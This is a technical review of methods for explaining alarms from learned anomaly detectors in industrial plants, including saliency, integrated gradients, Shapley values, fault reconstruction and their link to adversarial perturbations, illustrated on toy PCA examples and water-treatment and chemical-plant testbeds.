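# Explaining Anomaly Alarms in Engineering Systems with Saliency and Adversarial Perturbations

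## Anomaly detectors and what an explanation of an alarm can mean

Anomaly detection in engineering means using measurements from a plant or machine to notice when it has stopped working normally. Water works, chemical plants, turbines and machine tools produce these measurements continuously, often from hundreds of sensors, and many detectors are now models that learn from recorded data. A learned detector typically outputs a single anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score doesn't show which pump or sensor to inspect. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) describes the difficulty this creates for a technician who maintains thousands of networked devices. Some device is probably faulty at any moment, ruling out false alarms takes time, and the score alone does little to help the technician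 choose a repair.

Researchers have proposed two families of explanation to fill this gap. Saliency methods measure how strongly each input affects the anomaly score. Adversarial methods look for the smallest input change that would silence the alarm, or train the model to resist such changes so that its reactions to each input become clearer. Both families explain the model, and drawing conclusions about the plant requires a further argument.

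### Why detectors learn from normal operation

Most engineering detectors train only on normal data because such data are plentiful. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out that attack data are rare for industrial control systems (ICS), the computers and networks that run a plant, and that a model trained on known attacks may not generalise to others. Defects in factory inspection are also infrequent and varied, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Engineers cannot list every fault in advance, so they model normal behaviour and treat departures from it as suspect.

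This approach has drawbacks. The training data may contain hidden attack samples, which *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal. Normal operation also varies, and *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) describes it as a union of many operating regimes, some of them rare. A single model of all these regimes can raise alarms on a rare but valid one, and a flexible model can reproduce certain faults so well that it misses them.

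In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) question the premise that detectors must learn from normal data only, since many plants keep records of past incidents. They trained a deliberately simple recurrent network on labelled incidents. Averaged over five public datasets and six metrics, it scored 39% above the mean of the methods that learn from normal data only. This does not show that it beats the best of those methods, and the approach cannot help a new plant with no recorded incidents. Still, the result suggests that some engineers are ignoring labels they already have.

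### From sensor readings to an alarm

The neural-network detectors that Fung and colleagues built follow the usual steps. At each moment, the model takes in the previous 50 readings from every sensor and every actuator (a part that acts on the process, such as a valve or a pump) and predicts the next reading of each. When the real readings arrive, the detector subtracts the predictions, squares the differences and averages them. Researchers call this average the reconstruction error, whether the model predicts the next readings or reproduces the current ones, and it is the most common anomaly score.

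Fung and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of each model's error on normal data held back from training. One normal reading in 2,000 therefore exceeds it. In a plant that logs one reading per second, that is about 43 seconds of false alarms a day, even if the plant has not changed since training.

Detectors that reproduce the current readings work by compression. The older standard model is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which normal readings vary most and discards the rest. In the notation of Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ABIGX*, a list of readings x becomes

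x̂ = PPᵀx

where the columns of the matrix P are the retained directions, which engineers compute from the covariance of normal data. Multiplying by Pᵀ compresses the readings and multiplying by P expands them again. An autoencoder does the same job with two neural networks trained together, an encoder that compresses and a decoder that expands, so it can also capture curved relations between variables:

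x̂ = decoder(encoder(x))

For both models the anomaly score is the squared distance between the measured and the reconstructed values,

SPE(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

which process engineers call the squared prediction error, or SPE. Their name for the threshold is the control limit.

Two flow meters on the same pipe, with no branch between them, agree in normal operation, so a PCA model with one component reconstructs both readings as their average. Suppose the readings, expressed as deviations from the usual flow, are 0 and 4. The model reconstructs both as 2, so each reading differs from its reconstruction by 2, and the SPE is 4 + 4 = 8. If the control limit is 2, the detector raises an alarm.

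Anomaly detectors perform fault detection, which determines only whether something is wrong. Fault classification assigns the readings to one of several known fault types, and it needs labelled examples of each type for training. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) describes detection as a binary problem and classification as a multi-class one. Fung and colleagues considered classification infeasible for large control systems because it requires an explicit list of expected faults and varied examples of each. Explaining a detector's alarm is a way to try to recover some of the information a classifier would have given, without the labels.

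### Attribution, gradient and adversarial perturbation

An attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For the two flow meters, the simplest attribution is each meter's squared error, which is 4 for both.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one reading changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the second meter's reading rises by a tiny amount, the SPE rises by four times that amount, while the same rise in the first meter's reading lowers the SPE equally because it brings the meters closer to agreement. A saliency map is an attribution made from these rates.

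An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that an optimisation procedure selects to alter the output as much as possible. Suppose the procedure may move the pair of readings by a straight-line distance of about 1.4 units. The largest reduction in the score comes from raising the first reading by 1 and lowering the second by 1, which brings the score from 8 down to 2, just enough to silence the alarm. Lowering only the second reading, by the full 1.4 units, would leave the score at about 3.3. Adversarial robustness is the distance the readings can move in the worst direction before the decision changes, which for this alarm is also about 1.4 units. The terms come from security, where an attacker would want to know this distance, but an engineer can run the same calculation to learn what the alarm depends on.

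Now suppose the second meter has drifted and the first is fine. All of these calculations still divide the responsibility evenly between them. The arithmetic is correct, but the model has learned only that the meters agree, and nobody can tell from two disagreeing readings alone which one is wrong. Someone has to check the pipe to find out.

### Faithfulness, root-cause accuracy and plausibility

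People judge explanations by three different criteria, often without separating them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Root-cause accuracy is how well it identifies the component that failed or that an attacker manipulated. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from work on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that many authors conflate the two, and that an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. Root-cause accuracy matters in engineering because there is usually a physical part to find.

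The even split between the flow meters is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it is only half right about the fault. The gap between faithfulness and correctness about the fault is larger in a real attack on a water-treatment testbed called SWaT. The attackers raised the reported value of AIT504, a sensor that measures the conductivity of water leaving the reverse-osmosis unit, which caused the reverse-osmosis sequence to shut down. One of Fung and colleagues' models registered an error on AIT504, but it was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had reacted and many other readings had drifted from their predicted values. A faithful explanation of that alarm would give most of the weight to those other readings, because they pushed the score over the threshold. It could send an operator to the wrong part of the plant, and it would probably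 look plausible because the readings it highlights really are abnormal.

Automatic control makes such cases likely. Controllers hold a variable steady by changing something else, and *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) describes how this suppresses a fault's effect in the controlled variable and moves it into flow rates or heating power. In Sipple and Youssef's example from building ventilation, a temperature sensor failed intermittently, and the visible symptom was an airflow far above its target. They therefore have the algorithm report symptoms and leave diagnosing the cause to an expert who knows the system.

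Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a better model and a more exact explanation could not turn an explanation of the model into an explanation of the real system. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with what happened, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. Neither test uses the causal structure of the real system, so a model that has captured that structure and one that merely tracks outcomes can both pass. Evidence that a model has captured the structure has to come from established theory or from an intervention on the system. Oh and Jin write about scientific discovery, and they accept that tracking outcomes is good enough for prediction. Their argument applies to engineering plants with little change, and it leaves explanations useful as hypotheses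 to test. Engineers can test them more easily than many scientists can, since a technician can often swap the suspect sensor and see what happens.

The engineering literature is not always this careful. Zhuo and colleagues write that variables with high contributions "are considered as the root cause of the anomaly". *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) is more cautious. It replaces one sensor's recent history with that sensor's median from training, recomputes the score, and treats a large drop as a sign that the sensor is the root cause. This changes the model's input but not the plant, and the paper states that its attributions are model-based and carry no guarantee about physical causes.

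Faithful explanations are also useful in themselves, mostly to whoever maintains the detector. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects in photographs. It had an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms and in which 1 is perfect. Their explanations revealed that the detector relied partly on fine image detail unrelated to the defects. A neater map marking only the defect would have hidden this reliance. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, that detail disappeared and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

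### The testbeds: SWaT, WADI and the Tennessee Eastman process

Measuring root-cause accuracy requires data in which the true cause of each anomaly is known. Much of the evidence comes from two small water systems in Singapore and one simulated chemical plant.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working scaled-down plant that filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) recorded its 51 sensors and actuators once per second during seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. In one attack, they made a tank-level sensor, LIT-301, falsely read 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller kept pumping as if the tank were too full, and the true level fell below the low mark. For every attack, the team logged the start and end, the components attacked, the false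 value and the intended damage, and they used this log to label the readings by hand.

Sources differ on the number of attacks. Goh and colleagues report 36, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41, and Fung and colleagues used 32, which contain 43 separate manipulations because some attacks hit several components at once. Two results on SWaT may therefore cover different attacks. The recording of normal data began with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill, so a model trained on all seven days also learns the start-up.

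WADI (Water Distribution) is a companion system with 123 sensors and actuators. The *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page of SUTD, the university that runs both testbeds, lists 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks. Fung and colleagues count 24 manipulations in those attacks. In 2019 SUTD issued a revised version of the dataset without the readings from periods when the plant was unstable.

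In both water datasets, the time series is labelled only as normal or attack, and separate documentation lists the attacked components. Neither source labels the kind of disturbance. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) gave attack periods their own behaviour labels, such as slow drift, sudden spikes or rapid switching, and trained an ordinary classifier on SWaT. Its F1, averaged over classes, was 85% for telling attack from normal and 38% for identifying the behaviour. The type of behaviour matters to an operator because a spike may call for an immediate shutdown and a drift for recalibration over several hours.

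The Tennessee Eastman process (TEP) exists only as a simulation. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) models a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator, a recycle stream, 12 adjustable valves and 41 measurements. The recorded runs Rieth contributed contain 52 variables sampled every three minutes. The fault starts one hour into each faulty training run and eight hours into each faulty test run. The label is a fault number from 1 to 20, according to the data description in *TEP-Fault-Detection*. A larger collection, *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, has 28 faults in six operating modes.

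A fault number identifies a disturbance, not a broken sensor, so anyone who scores attributions against it must first decide which variables count as correct. Fung and colleagues avoided this problem by modifying the simulator to overwrite one sensor or actuator at a time, with shifts of two to five standard deviations. Of 100 runs, 11 triggered a shutdown that prevented data collection, leaving 89 in which the manipulated sensor or actuator is known.

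TEP is also an easy test. Its standard faults persist to the end of the run, several of them start as abrupt step changes, and its sensor noise is roughly 0.1%. Hartung and colleagues ran 30 detectors on TEP and on data from a pilot distillation plant, where sensor noise is 0.5 to 2%, faults develop gradually, and controllers partly compensate for them. The average F1 was 0.859 on TEP and 0.532 on the pilot-plant data. These scores measure only detection, but the controllers' compensation can also put the largest error in a variable away from the part that broke, so there is little reason to expect explanations to transfer from TEP to a real plant any better than the alarms do.

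## Computing saliency for an anomaly score

Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, which output a score for each class. These methods measure how the inputs affect one of those scores. The network inside an anomaly detector instead outputs reconstructed or predicted readings, none of which is the anomaly score. The usual adaptation is to treat the squared error as the model's last step and explain that number instead of a class score, as Fung and colleagues did for their control-system detectors.

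A small detector can illustrate the methods. Three sensors measure the same quantity, so normal readings are nearly equal and lie along the direction (1, 1, 1). As with the two flow meters, a one-component PCA model reconstructs each reading as the average. The part it fails to reconstruct is the residual,

r = Cx, with C = I − (1/3)·(matrix of ones)

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the sensors read x = (13, 10, 10). Their average is 11, the residual is (2, −1, −1), and the anomaly score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Since two sensors agree, the likeliest explanation is that the first one reads 3 too high.

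### Raw errors, gradients and smearing

Process engineers call a bar chart of the sensors' squared errors a contribution plot:

contribution_i = (x_i − x̂_i)²

Here the contributions are (4, 1, 1). They cost nothing extra, because the detector has already computed them to get the score.

The two healthy sensors receive a third of the total. This smearing comes from the reconstruction. The high reading pulls the average up from 10 to 11, so the healthy sensors now differ from their reconstructed values too. In general, a fault of size f on the first sensor adds f times the first column of C to the residual, and every non-zero entry in that column adds error to another sensor. A PCA detector needs those entries because they encode the relations between sensors that it checks. Zhuo and colleagues describe a second kind of smearing in fault classifiers, which put weight on irrelevant variables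 because they must also tell one fault from another.

In the three-sensor detector, a single faulty sensor always has the largest error because the sensors are interchangeable. In other models, a variable other than the faulty one can have the largest error. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, trained a PCA model on car specifications and then altered one value at a time. In one trial, altering a car's weight produced the largest error on its engine size.

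In symbols, the plain gradient is

gradient_i = ∂SPE/∂x_i

For a PCA detector, the gradient is twice the residual, 2r, which is (4, −2, −2) in the example. Ranking sensors by the size of their gradient entries therefore gives the same order as the contribution plot. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model compute all the derivatives.

The two rankings can differ in a non-linear detector. In an autoencoder, a reading affects the score by being compared with its own reconstruction and also by changing all the reconstructions:

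∂SPE/∂x = 2r − 2Jᵀr

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the reconstructed values with respect to the readings. For PCA, the second term is zero. For a forecasting detector, Fung and colleagues differentiate with respect to the previous 50 readings but not the newest one, so only the second term remains. When a sudden fault begins, those 50 readings all predate it, so the gradient gives no weight to the reading that caused the error.

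Fung and colleagues use the term "saliency map" for the gradient multiplied by the input, which gives (52, −20, −20) here. This product depends on where the measuring scale has its zero. Adding 100 to all three readings leaves the residual and the score unchanged, but the attribution becomes (452, −220, −220). If engineers first standardise each sensor so that its normal average is zero, the multiplication uses the distance from that average, which at least has a physical meaning.

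SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the input, computes the gradient, and averages over n repeats:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) · Σ ∂SPE(x + ε)/∂x_i

Fung and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input, with noise scaled to a tenth of the data's range, and again multiplied the result by the input. A PCA detector's gradient is linear in the readings, so the noise averages out and the answer is still (4, −2, −2), after fifty times as many gradient calculations. Smoothing can help only where the gradient changes erratically from point to point. Fung and colleagues suggest that it helps less with plant data than with photographs because plant dynamics are more precise.

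Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input. Each filter k produces an activation A_k(t) at every position t. The method runs the detector forward, propagates the derivatives of the score back to a chosen layer, averages them for each filter, and uses the averages as weights:

w_k = average over t of ∂SPE/∂A_k(t)

map(t) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(t))

Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as one gradient. How to read its map depends on what each position represents. In a photograph of a product, a position is a place, so the map can mark a region. In a detector that slides its filters along time, a position is a moment, and the first layer has usually combined all the sensors, so the map shows when the readings became unusual but not which sensor was responsible. Grad-CAM does not apply to the three-sensor PCA model because that model has no convolutional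 layer.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares the reading with a baseline x′ and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂SPE(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, one picks a baseline, places evenly spaced points on the line between it and the reading, and averages the gradients at those points. Each sensor's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference in score between the reading and the baseline. Fung and colleagues used 200 points, so each explanation required 200 gradients.

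For the three-sensor detector, the integral has a simple form whenever the baseline is three equal values (b, b, b):

IG_i = (x_i − b) · r_i

A zero baseline gives attributions of (26, −10, −10), and the baseline (10, 10, 10) gives (6, 0, 0). The baseline (13, 13, 13) gives (0, 3, 3), which attributes the whole alarm to the two healthy sensors because their readings are below 13. Each set of attributions adds up to 6, and the detector scores all three baselines as zero, so the model gives no basis for choosing between them. An engineer who knows that the plant is running at 10 can rule out the baseline of 13, but this knowledge comes from outside the detector.

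*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) argues that needing a baseline greatly limits the usefulness of integrated gradients for anomalies, because a valid baseline is hard to find except in fields with a universally accepted way of preparing the data.

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline by using the training point nearest to the anomaly among those the detector classifies as normal with high confidence. If the normal data contain every level, the nearest normal point to (13, 10, 10) by straight-line distance is (11, 11, 11). The attributions from that baseline are (4, 1, 1), which match the contribution plot and so have the same smearing. Zhuo and colleagues proved that this equality holds for PCA detectors in general when the baseline is the nearest point of zero score.

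Plants with several normal operating levels are harder to handle. Fung and colleagues use each sensor's average normal value as the baseline. If this plant spends half its time at 10 and half at 20, the baseline is 15, a level at which the plant never runs. The attributions become (−4, 5, 5), so the faulty sensor appears to have reduced the score and the healthy ones appear to have caused all of the increase.

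A variant called expected gradients draws many baselines at random from normal data and averages the results. In this plant, averaging (6, 0, 0) from the lower level with (−14, 10, 10) from the upper one gives the same (−4, 5, 5). Neither method improved on the simpler gradient in tests by Fung and colleagues, who suspect this is partly because normal plant behaviour is too varied for one reference input, or even a sample of them, to represent. Sipple and Youssef warn that choosing the points with the highest normal scores as baselines may leave out an operating mode when some modes have much more data than others.

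### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Occlusion replaces a sensor's values and records how much the score changes. It needs no access to the model's internals. Fung and colleagues implemented two versions. The subtractive version starts from the alarm and replaces one sensor with its baseline value, while the additive version starts from the baseline and inserts one sensor's alarm value:

subtractive_i = SPE(x) − SPE(x with x′_i in place of x_i)

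additive_i = SPE(x′ with x_i in place of x′_i) − SPE(x′)

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. To apply them, let v(S) be the score when the sensors in the set S keep their alarm readings and the rest take replacement values. The attribution of sensor i is its average effect on v over all orders in which the d sensors could be switched to their alarm readings:

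φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. An exact answer requires evaluating all 2ᵈ possible sets, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators. The popular SHAP software therefore approximates the values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.

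LIME also fits a linear model, but to random variations of the input close to the alarm, and uses the fitted coefficients as attributions. As the variations shrink, the coefficients approach the gradient, so LIME applied to the total score in the example gives about (4, −2, −2). It needs one model evaluation per variation. LEMNA, a related method built for security applications, fits a mixture of linear models to capture sharper changes in the score.

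The following table shows the methods' results for the reading (13, 10, 10), first with the baseline at the plant's current level and then at its long-run average.

| Method | Baseline (10, 10, 10) | Baseline (15, 15, 15) | Extra work per alarm, d sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | None |
| Gradient | (4, −2, −2) | (4, −2, −2) | 1 gradient |
| Integrated gradients | (6, 0, 0) | (−4, 5, 5) | 200 gradients |
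| Occlusion, subtractive | (6, 0, 0) | (−10.7, −6.7, −6.7) | d evaluations |
| Occlusion, additive | (6, 0, 0) | (2.7, 16.7, 16.7) | d evaluations |
| Shapley values, exact | (6, 0, 0) | (−4, 5, 5) | 2ᵈ evaluations |

Every method that uses a baseline isolates the faulty sensor when the baseline is right, but ranks it last when the baseline is wrong. Shapley values exactly match integrated gradients here because the score is quadratic, and Idé and Abe derive a more general equivalence between Shapley values and integrated gradients averaged over baselines. Switching from gradients to SHAP therefore still requires choosing a baseline.

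### Explaining only the sensor with the highest error

The standard LIME and SHAP programs are designed for a model with one output, but a reconstruction model has one output per sensor. A common workaround is to explain only the sensor with the highest error. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version, which explains the few features with the highest errors. For each of these, it uses KernelSHAP to measure how the other features affected the reconstructed value. It labels an influence as contributing if it pushed the reconstruction away from the measured value, and as offsetting if it pushed it closer. Fung and colleagues used a simpler form for SHAP, LIME and LEMNA, explaining only the worst sensor.

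In the example, the first sensor has the largest reconstruction error, and the model reconstructs it as the average of all three readings, 11. LIME gives each sensor a coefficient of 1/3, as it would for any reading, whether or not there was an alarm. SHAP, using the plant's average of 15 as its reference, gives (−0.67, −1.67, −1.67). Antwarg and colleagues leave out the explained sensor's own value and would list the second and third sensors as contributing, because they keep the reconstruction below the measured 13. This reasonably explains why the model expected a lower reading, but it doesn't locate the fault, because the second and third sensors are working.

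Idé and Abe call LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients "deviation-agnostic" because they explain a model's prediction f(x) without using the measured value y that the user compares it with. If a forecasting detector predicts 11 for a sensor, the explanation is the same whether the sensor then reads 13, 9 or exactly 11. Applying these methods to f(x) − y does not help, because y is a constant and drops out.

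Squaring the difference does bring the measurement in:

∂(f − y)²/∂x_i = 2(f − y) · ∂f/∂x_i

With a single output, the deviation multiplies every attribution by the same factor, so the ranking by size does not change. With many outputs, it gives more weight to the sensors the model predicted badly. This is a good reason to explain the total error, which LIME and SHAP can do because it is a single number. Takeishi computed Shapley values for the total error in the same year that Antwarg and colleagues published their method. SHAP or LIME results for a detector can therefore come from either of two calculations, and Fung and colleagues report results from the workaround.

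### Replacing a sensor's values realistically

Occlusion and SHAP run the detector on inputs that mix readings from the alarm with replacement values. If the replacement values are inconsistent with the remaining readings, the detector responds to that mismatch. Marginal replacement can cause this because it draws a sensor's new value from everything that sensor normally reads, regardless of the other sensors. In the plant that alternates between 10 and 20, half the draws for the first sensor are 20. These draws produce the input (20, 10, 10), which scores 66.7, eleven times the original alarm's score. Averaged over both levels, the attributions are (−27.3, −23.3, −23.3), so the faulty sensor ranks last. Conditional replacement draws only from values that are normal given the other sensors' readings. For the first sensor, the only such value is 10, and the attributions become (6, 0, 0).

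Takeishi worked out conditional replacement exactly for PCA. Treating the normal data as a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ and an average of zero, the expected values of the missing sensors M given the known sensors S are

E[x_M | x_S] = Σ_MS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · x_S

A second formula gives the spread around these values, and the two formulas together determine v(S) without retraining the model or storing its data. Takeishi then averages over randomly drawn orders of the sensors to avoid trying all 2ᵈ sets. In any detector of this type, reconstruction error works as an anomaly score because the variables depend on one another, so an explanation that assumes they are independent contradicts the premise of the detector.

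Neural-network detectors have no such formula. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, approximate the conditional distribution by looking up similar moments in the plant's history. For a window W of recent readings with anomaly score f(W), they define both kinds of attribution for sensor j as the average of

f(W) − f(W with sensor j's values replaced by W′_j)

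In the marginal version, W′_j comes from the distribution p(W_j) of that sensor's normal histories. In the conditional version it comes from p(W_j | W₋ⱼ), the normal histories given the rest of the window. They prove that the two attributions can differ by at most

L · W₁( p(W_j | W₋ⱼ), p(W_j) )

Here L is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the sensor's values change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution's values must move to match the other. For the first sensor in the example, W₁ is 5 because half of the marginal draws are 10 too high. The score changes at a rate of at most 13.3 between 10 and 20, so the bound is 66.7, while the actual difference is 33.3.

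The bound implies that the two attributions agree when a sensor is independent of the others, and it allows a large gap when sensors are tightly linked, as they are in most plants. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not show that the gap is large in a given case or that the conditional attribution is closer to the real fault. It also requires a limited range of readings, because a squared error grows ever more steeply and no single L holds for all possible values.

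To find replacement values for sensor j, Mishra and colleagues search a library of normal windows for the three that best match the alarm window on the other sensors, and take sensor j's values from those. A window with 50 readings from each of 51 sensors contains 2,550 numbers, and distances between windows that large are unreliable because irrelevant fluctuations dominate them. The search therefore compares compressed versions. One variant uses 8 numbers from a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose compressed code follows a probability distribution. The other uses 10 numbers from UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. In one illustrated case, using randomly chosen normal windows instead of matched ones spread the attribution over several sensors that were not at fault.

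By their formula, each explanation on SWaT takes about 3 × 51 = 153 runs of the detector. The measured time was about 22 seconds per window, slightly longer than KernelSHAP's 18.7 seconds on the same task. That is acceptable after an alarm but too slow for continuous use in a plant that logs data every second.

Conditional replacement also smears some attribution onto healthy sensors. Suppose the plant can run at any level, with very little sensor noise. To explain the second sensor, the method must find normal moments when the other two read 13 and 10, but there are none. The closest match is a level of 11.5. Inserting 11.5 lowers the score from 6 to 4.5, so the healthy sensor receives 1.5, and the attributions are (6, 1.5, 1.5). This happens because the faulty reading is part of the context used to judge the other sensors, and the problem should get worse when an attack or the plant's own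 reaction has moved several sensors.

Under the same assumptions, Takeishi's Shapley values, scaled to add up to the score, are (3.5, 1.25, 1.25). The faulty sensor's share is 58%, down from 67% in the contribution plot, because for some sets of sensors the method fills in the missing values to match the faulty one. On the car data, the Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than raw errors did, so which method does better depends on how the variables are related.

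### Grouping sensors and time steps

Detectors usually take in a window of time, so every sensor supplies many inputs. The common practice is to compute an attribution for each reading and then sum the attributions by sensor. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the inputs first and then computes one Shapley value per group. Unlike the detectors above, its detector for SWaT is a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and it outputs a probability. It takes in 10 seconds of data at a time, with 69 columns, or 690 inputs. The columns outnumber the 44 active sensors and actuators because each state of a valve or pump has its own column.

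They group these inputs in three ways, depending on what the operator wants to know. Ten groups, one for each second, show when the window became abnormal. Forty-four groups show which sensor or actuator mattered, and six show which stage of the plant mattered. Replacing a whole group at once also prevents some impossible inputs, such as a sensor history that mixes seconds from different days or a valve that is both open and closed.

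Grouping does not prevent sensor readings from conflicting with each other. ShaTS still uses marginal replacement, filling in missing groups from a background set of 500 windows without checking whether the new values are consistent with the remaining groups. About 12% of those windows come from attacks, matching the proportion in the training data, so its attributions compare an alarm with a mixture of normal and attacked operation.

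For a quadratic score such as the PCA detector's, grouping the inputs before computing Shapley values gives the same result as computing a value for each input and then summing within each group. Exact results can differ only if the score depends on three or more inputs acting together. Any other difference comes from sampling, which is a concern when KernelSHAP estimates 690 values from 3,428 sampled sets. ShaTS has far fewer values to estimate. For the six stages, it allows up to 120 sets per value and only 32 exist, so its result is exact for the chosen background set.

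Having fewer groups also keeps the running time stable. Franco de la Peña and colleagues set a limit of one second per window to match SWaT's logging rate. ShaTS met this limit in most of their configurations, and its running time hardly changed as the window grew from 2 to 60 seconds, while KernelSHAP soon exceeded it. Mishra and colleagues measured 21.8 seconds per window for ShaTS with a different detector and hardware. An engineer who needs explanations in real time would have to measure the delay on the plant's own detector.

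## Explaining an alarm by the smallest change that would silence it

Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values compare the reading that raised an alarm with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make the faulty sensor look normal. One way to avoid this is to search for the baseline by changing the abnormal reading as little as possible until the anomaly score returns to normal. The changes then serve as the explanation. Process engineers have done this since the 1990s and call it fault reconstruction. Security researchers run almost the same search to fool a model. Researchers in explainable AI use it to produce counterfactuals, which are inputs close to the original for which the model gives a different output.

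### Repairing one sensor at a time

Fault reconstruction tries each sensor in turn. It keeps the other readings fixed and finds the correction that lowers the score most:

f_i = the value of f that minimises SPE(x − f·ξ_i)

Here ξ_i is a list with a 1 for sensor i and zeros elsewhere. For a PCA detector, the answer is f_i = r_i / c_ii, where r_i is the sensor's residual and c_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of C, the matrix that turns readings into residuals.

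In the three-sensor detector, every c_ii is 2/3. The reading (13, 10, 10) has the residual (2, −1, −1), so the correction for the first sensor is 2 divided by 2/3, or 3. Subtracting 3 from the first sensor's value gives (10, 10, 10), which scores zero. The best correction to the second or third sensor alone raises its value to 11.5 and lowers the score only from 6 to 4.5.

In 2008, Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, turned these corrections into an attribution. A sensor's reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) is the amount by which its best correction lowers the score:

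RBC_i = SPE(x) − SPE(x − f_i·ξ_i) = r_i² / c_ii

The contributions in the example are (6, 1.5, 1.5). They add up to 9, although the score is 6, because each one comes from a separate repair. Conditional replacement gave the same numbers for a plant with very little sensor noise, since the value implied by the other sensors also minimises the score there.

The contribution plot uses r_i² alone, so the only difference is the division by c_ii. The entry c_ii is the fraction of a sensor's fault that remains in its own residual after the model has absorbed the rest into its reconstruction. When this fraction is small, the contribution plot understates the fault, and dividing by c_ii compensates for that.

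Alcala and Qin proved what this correction achieves when a single sensor fails so badly that everything else in the reading is negligible. If sensor j has a fault of size f, sensor i acquires a residual of c_ij·f. The contribution plot then assigns c_jj²f² to the faulty sensor and c_ij²f² to the healthy one, and nothing prevents the second number from being larger. RBC assigns them c_jj·f² and c_ij²f²/c_ii. Because the SPE can never be negative, the entries of C must satisfy

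c_ii · c_jj ≥ c_ij²

and it follows that no healthy sensor can have a larger RBC than the faulty one.

They describe this as a guarantee of correct diagnosis, but the inequality allows ties. Their own example of a misleading contribution plot uses a detector that checks only one relation among three variables. If the relation weights the variables by 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the third reads 7 too high, the contribution plot gives about (2.9, 0.7, 0.3), which ranks the faulty variable last. RBC gives (4, 4, 4), because adjusting any one of the variables restores the relation, so each receives the whole score. The two disagreeing flow meters tie for the same reason, at 8 each. RBC can single out a sensor only if the detector checks more than one relation involving it.

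Noise matters more when faults are smaller. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of varying size in a six-variable process. Among the faults that the SPE detected, RBC ranked the right sensor first in 90.9% of cases and the contribution plot did so in 78.3%. With RBC, a fault in one sensor can still push a healthy sensor's contribution over its limit, so they advise against judging each sensor by its own threshold.

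The formula also works for directions that involve several sensors. If engineers know that a leaking valve raises one flow and lowers another in a fixed proportion, they can replace ξ_i with that pattern and measure how much of the alarm it accounts for. Alcala and Qin later extended the method to a non-linear form of PCA in *Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis*.

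### ABIGX and the link to adversarial attacks

Someone who has sabotaged a plant and wants to hide it has to falsify readings until the detector stays quiet. With access to only k sensors, the attacker would solve this problem:

minimise SPE(x′), changing at most k readings of x

Finding the smallest change that would silence an alarm is a sparse adversarial attack. Zhuo and colleagues proved, by writing the two problems side by side, that the attack and fault reconstruction are the same optimisation if only one sensor can change and that sensor is fixed in advance. An attacker who could also choose the sensor would run the reconstruction for each one and keep the best result.

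The equivalence is useful because attack algorithms can search over combinations of sensors. Repairing one sensor at a time cannot undo two simultaneous faults, and the 51 sensors and actuators of the SWaT testbed form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 triples. Zhuo and colleagues therefore let all readings change at once and limit the total distance:

minimise SPE(x′) subject to ‖x − x′‖_p ≤ η

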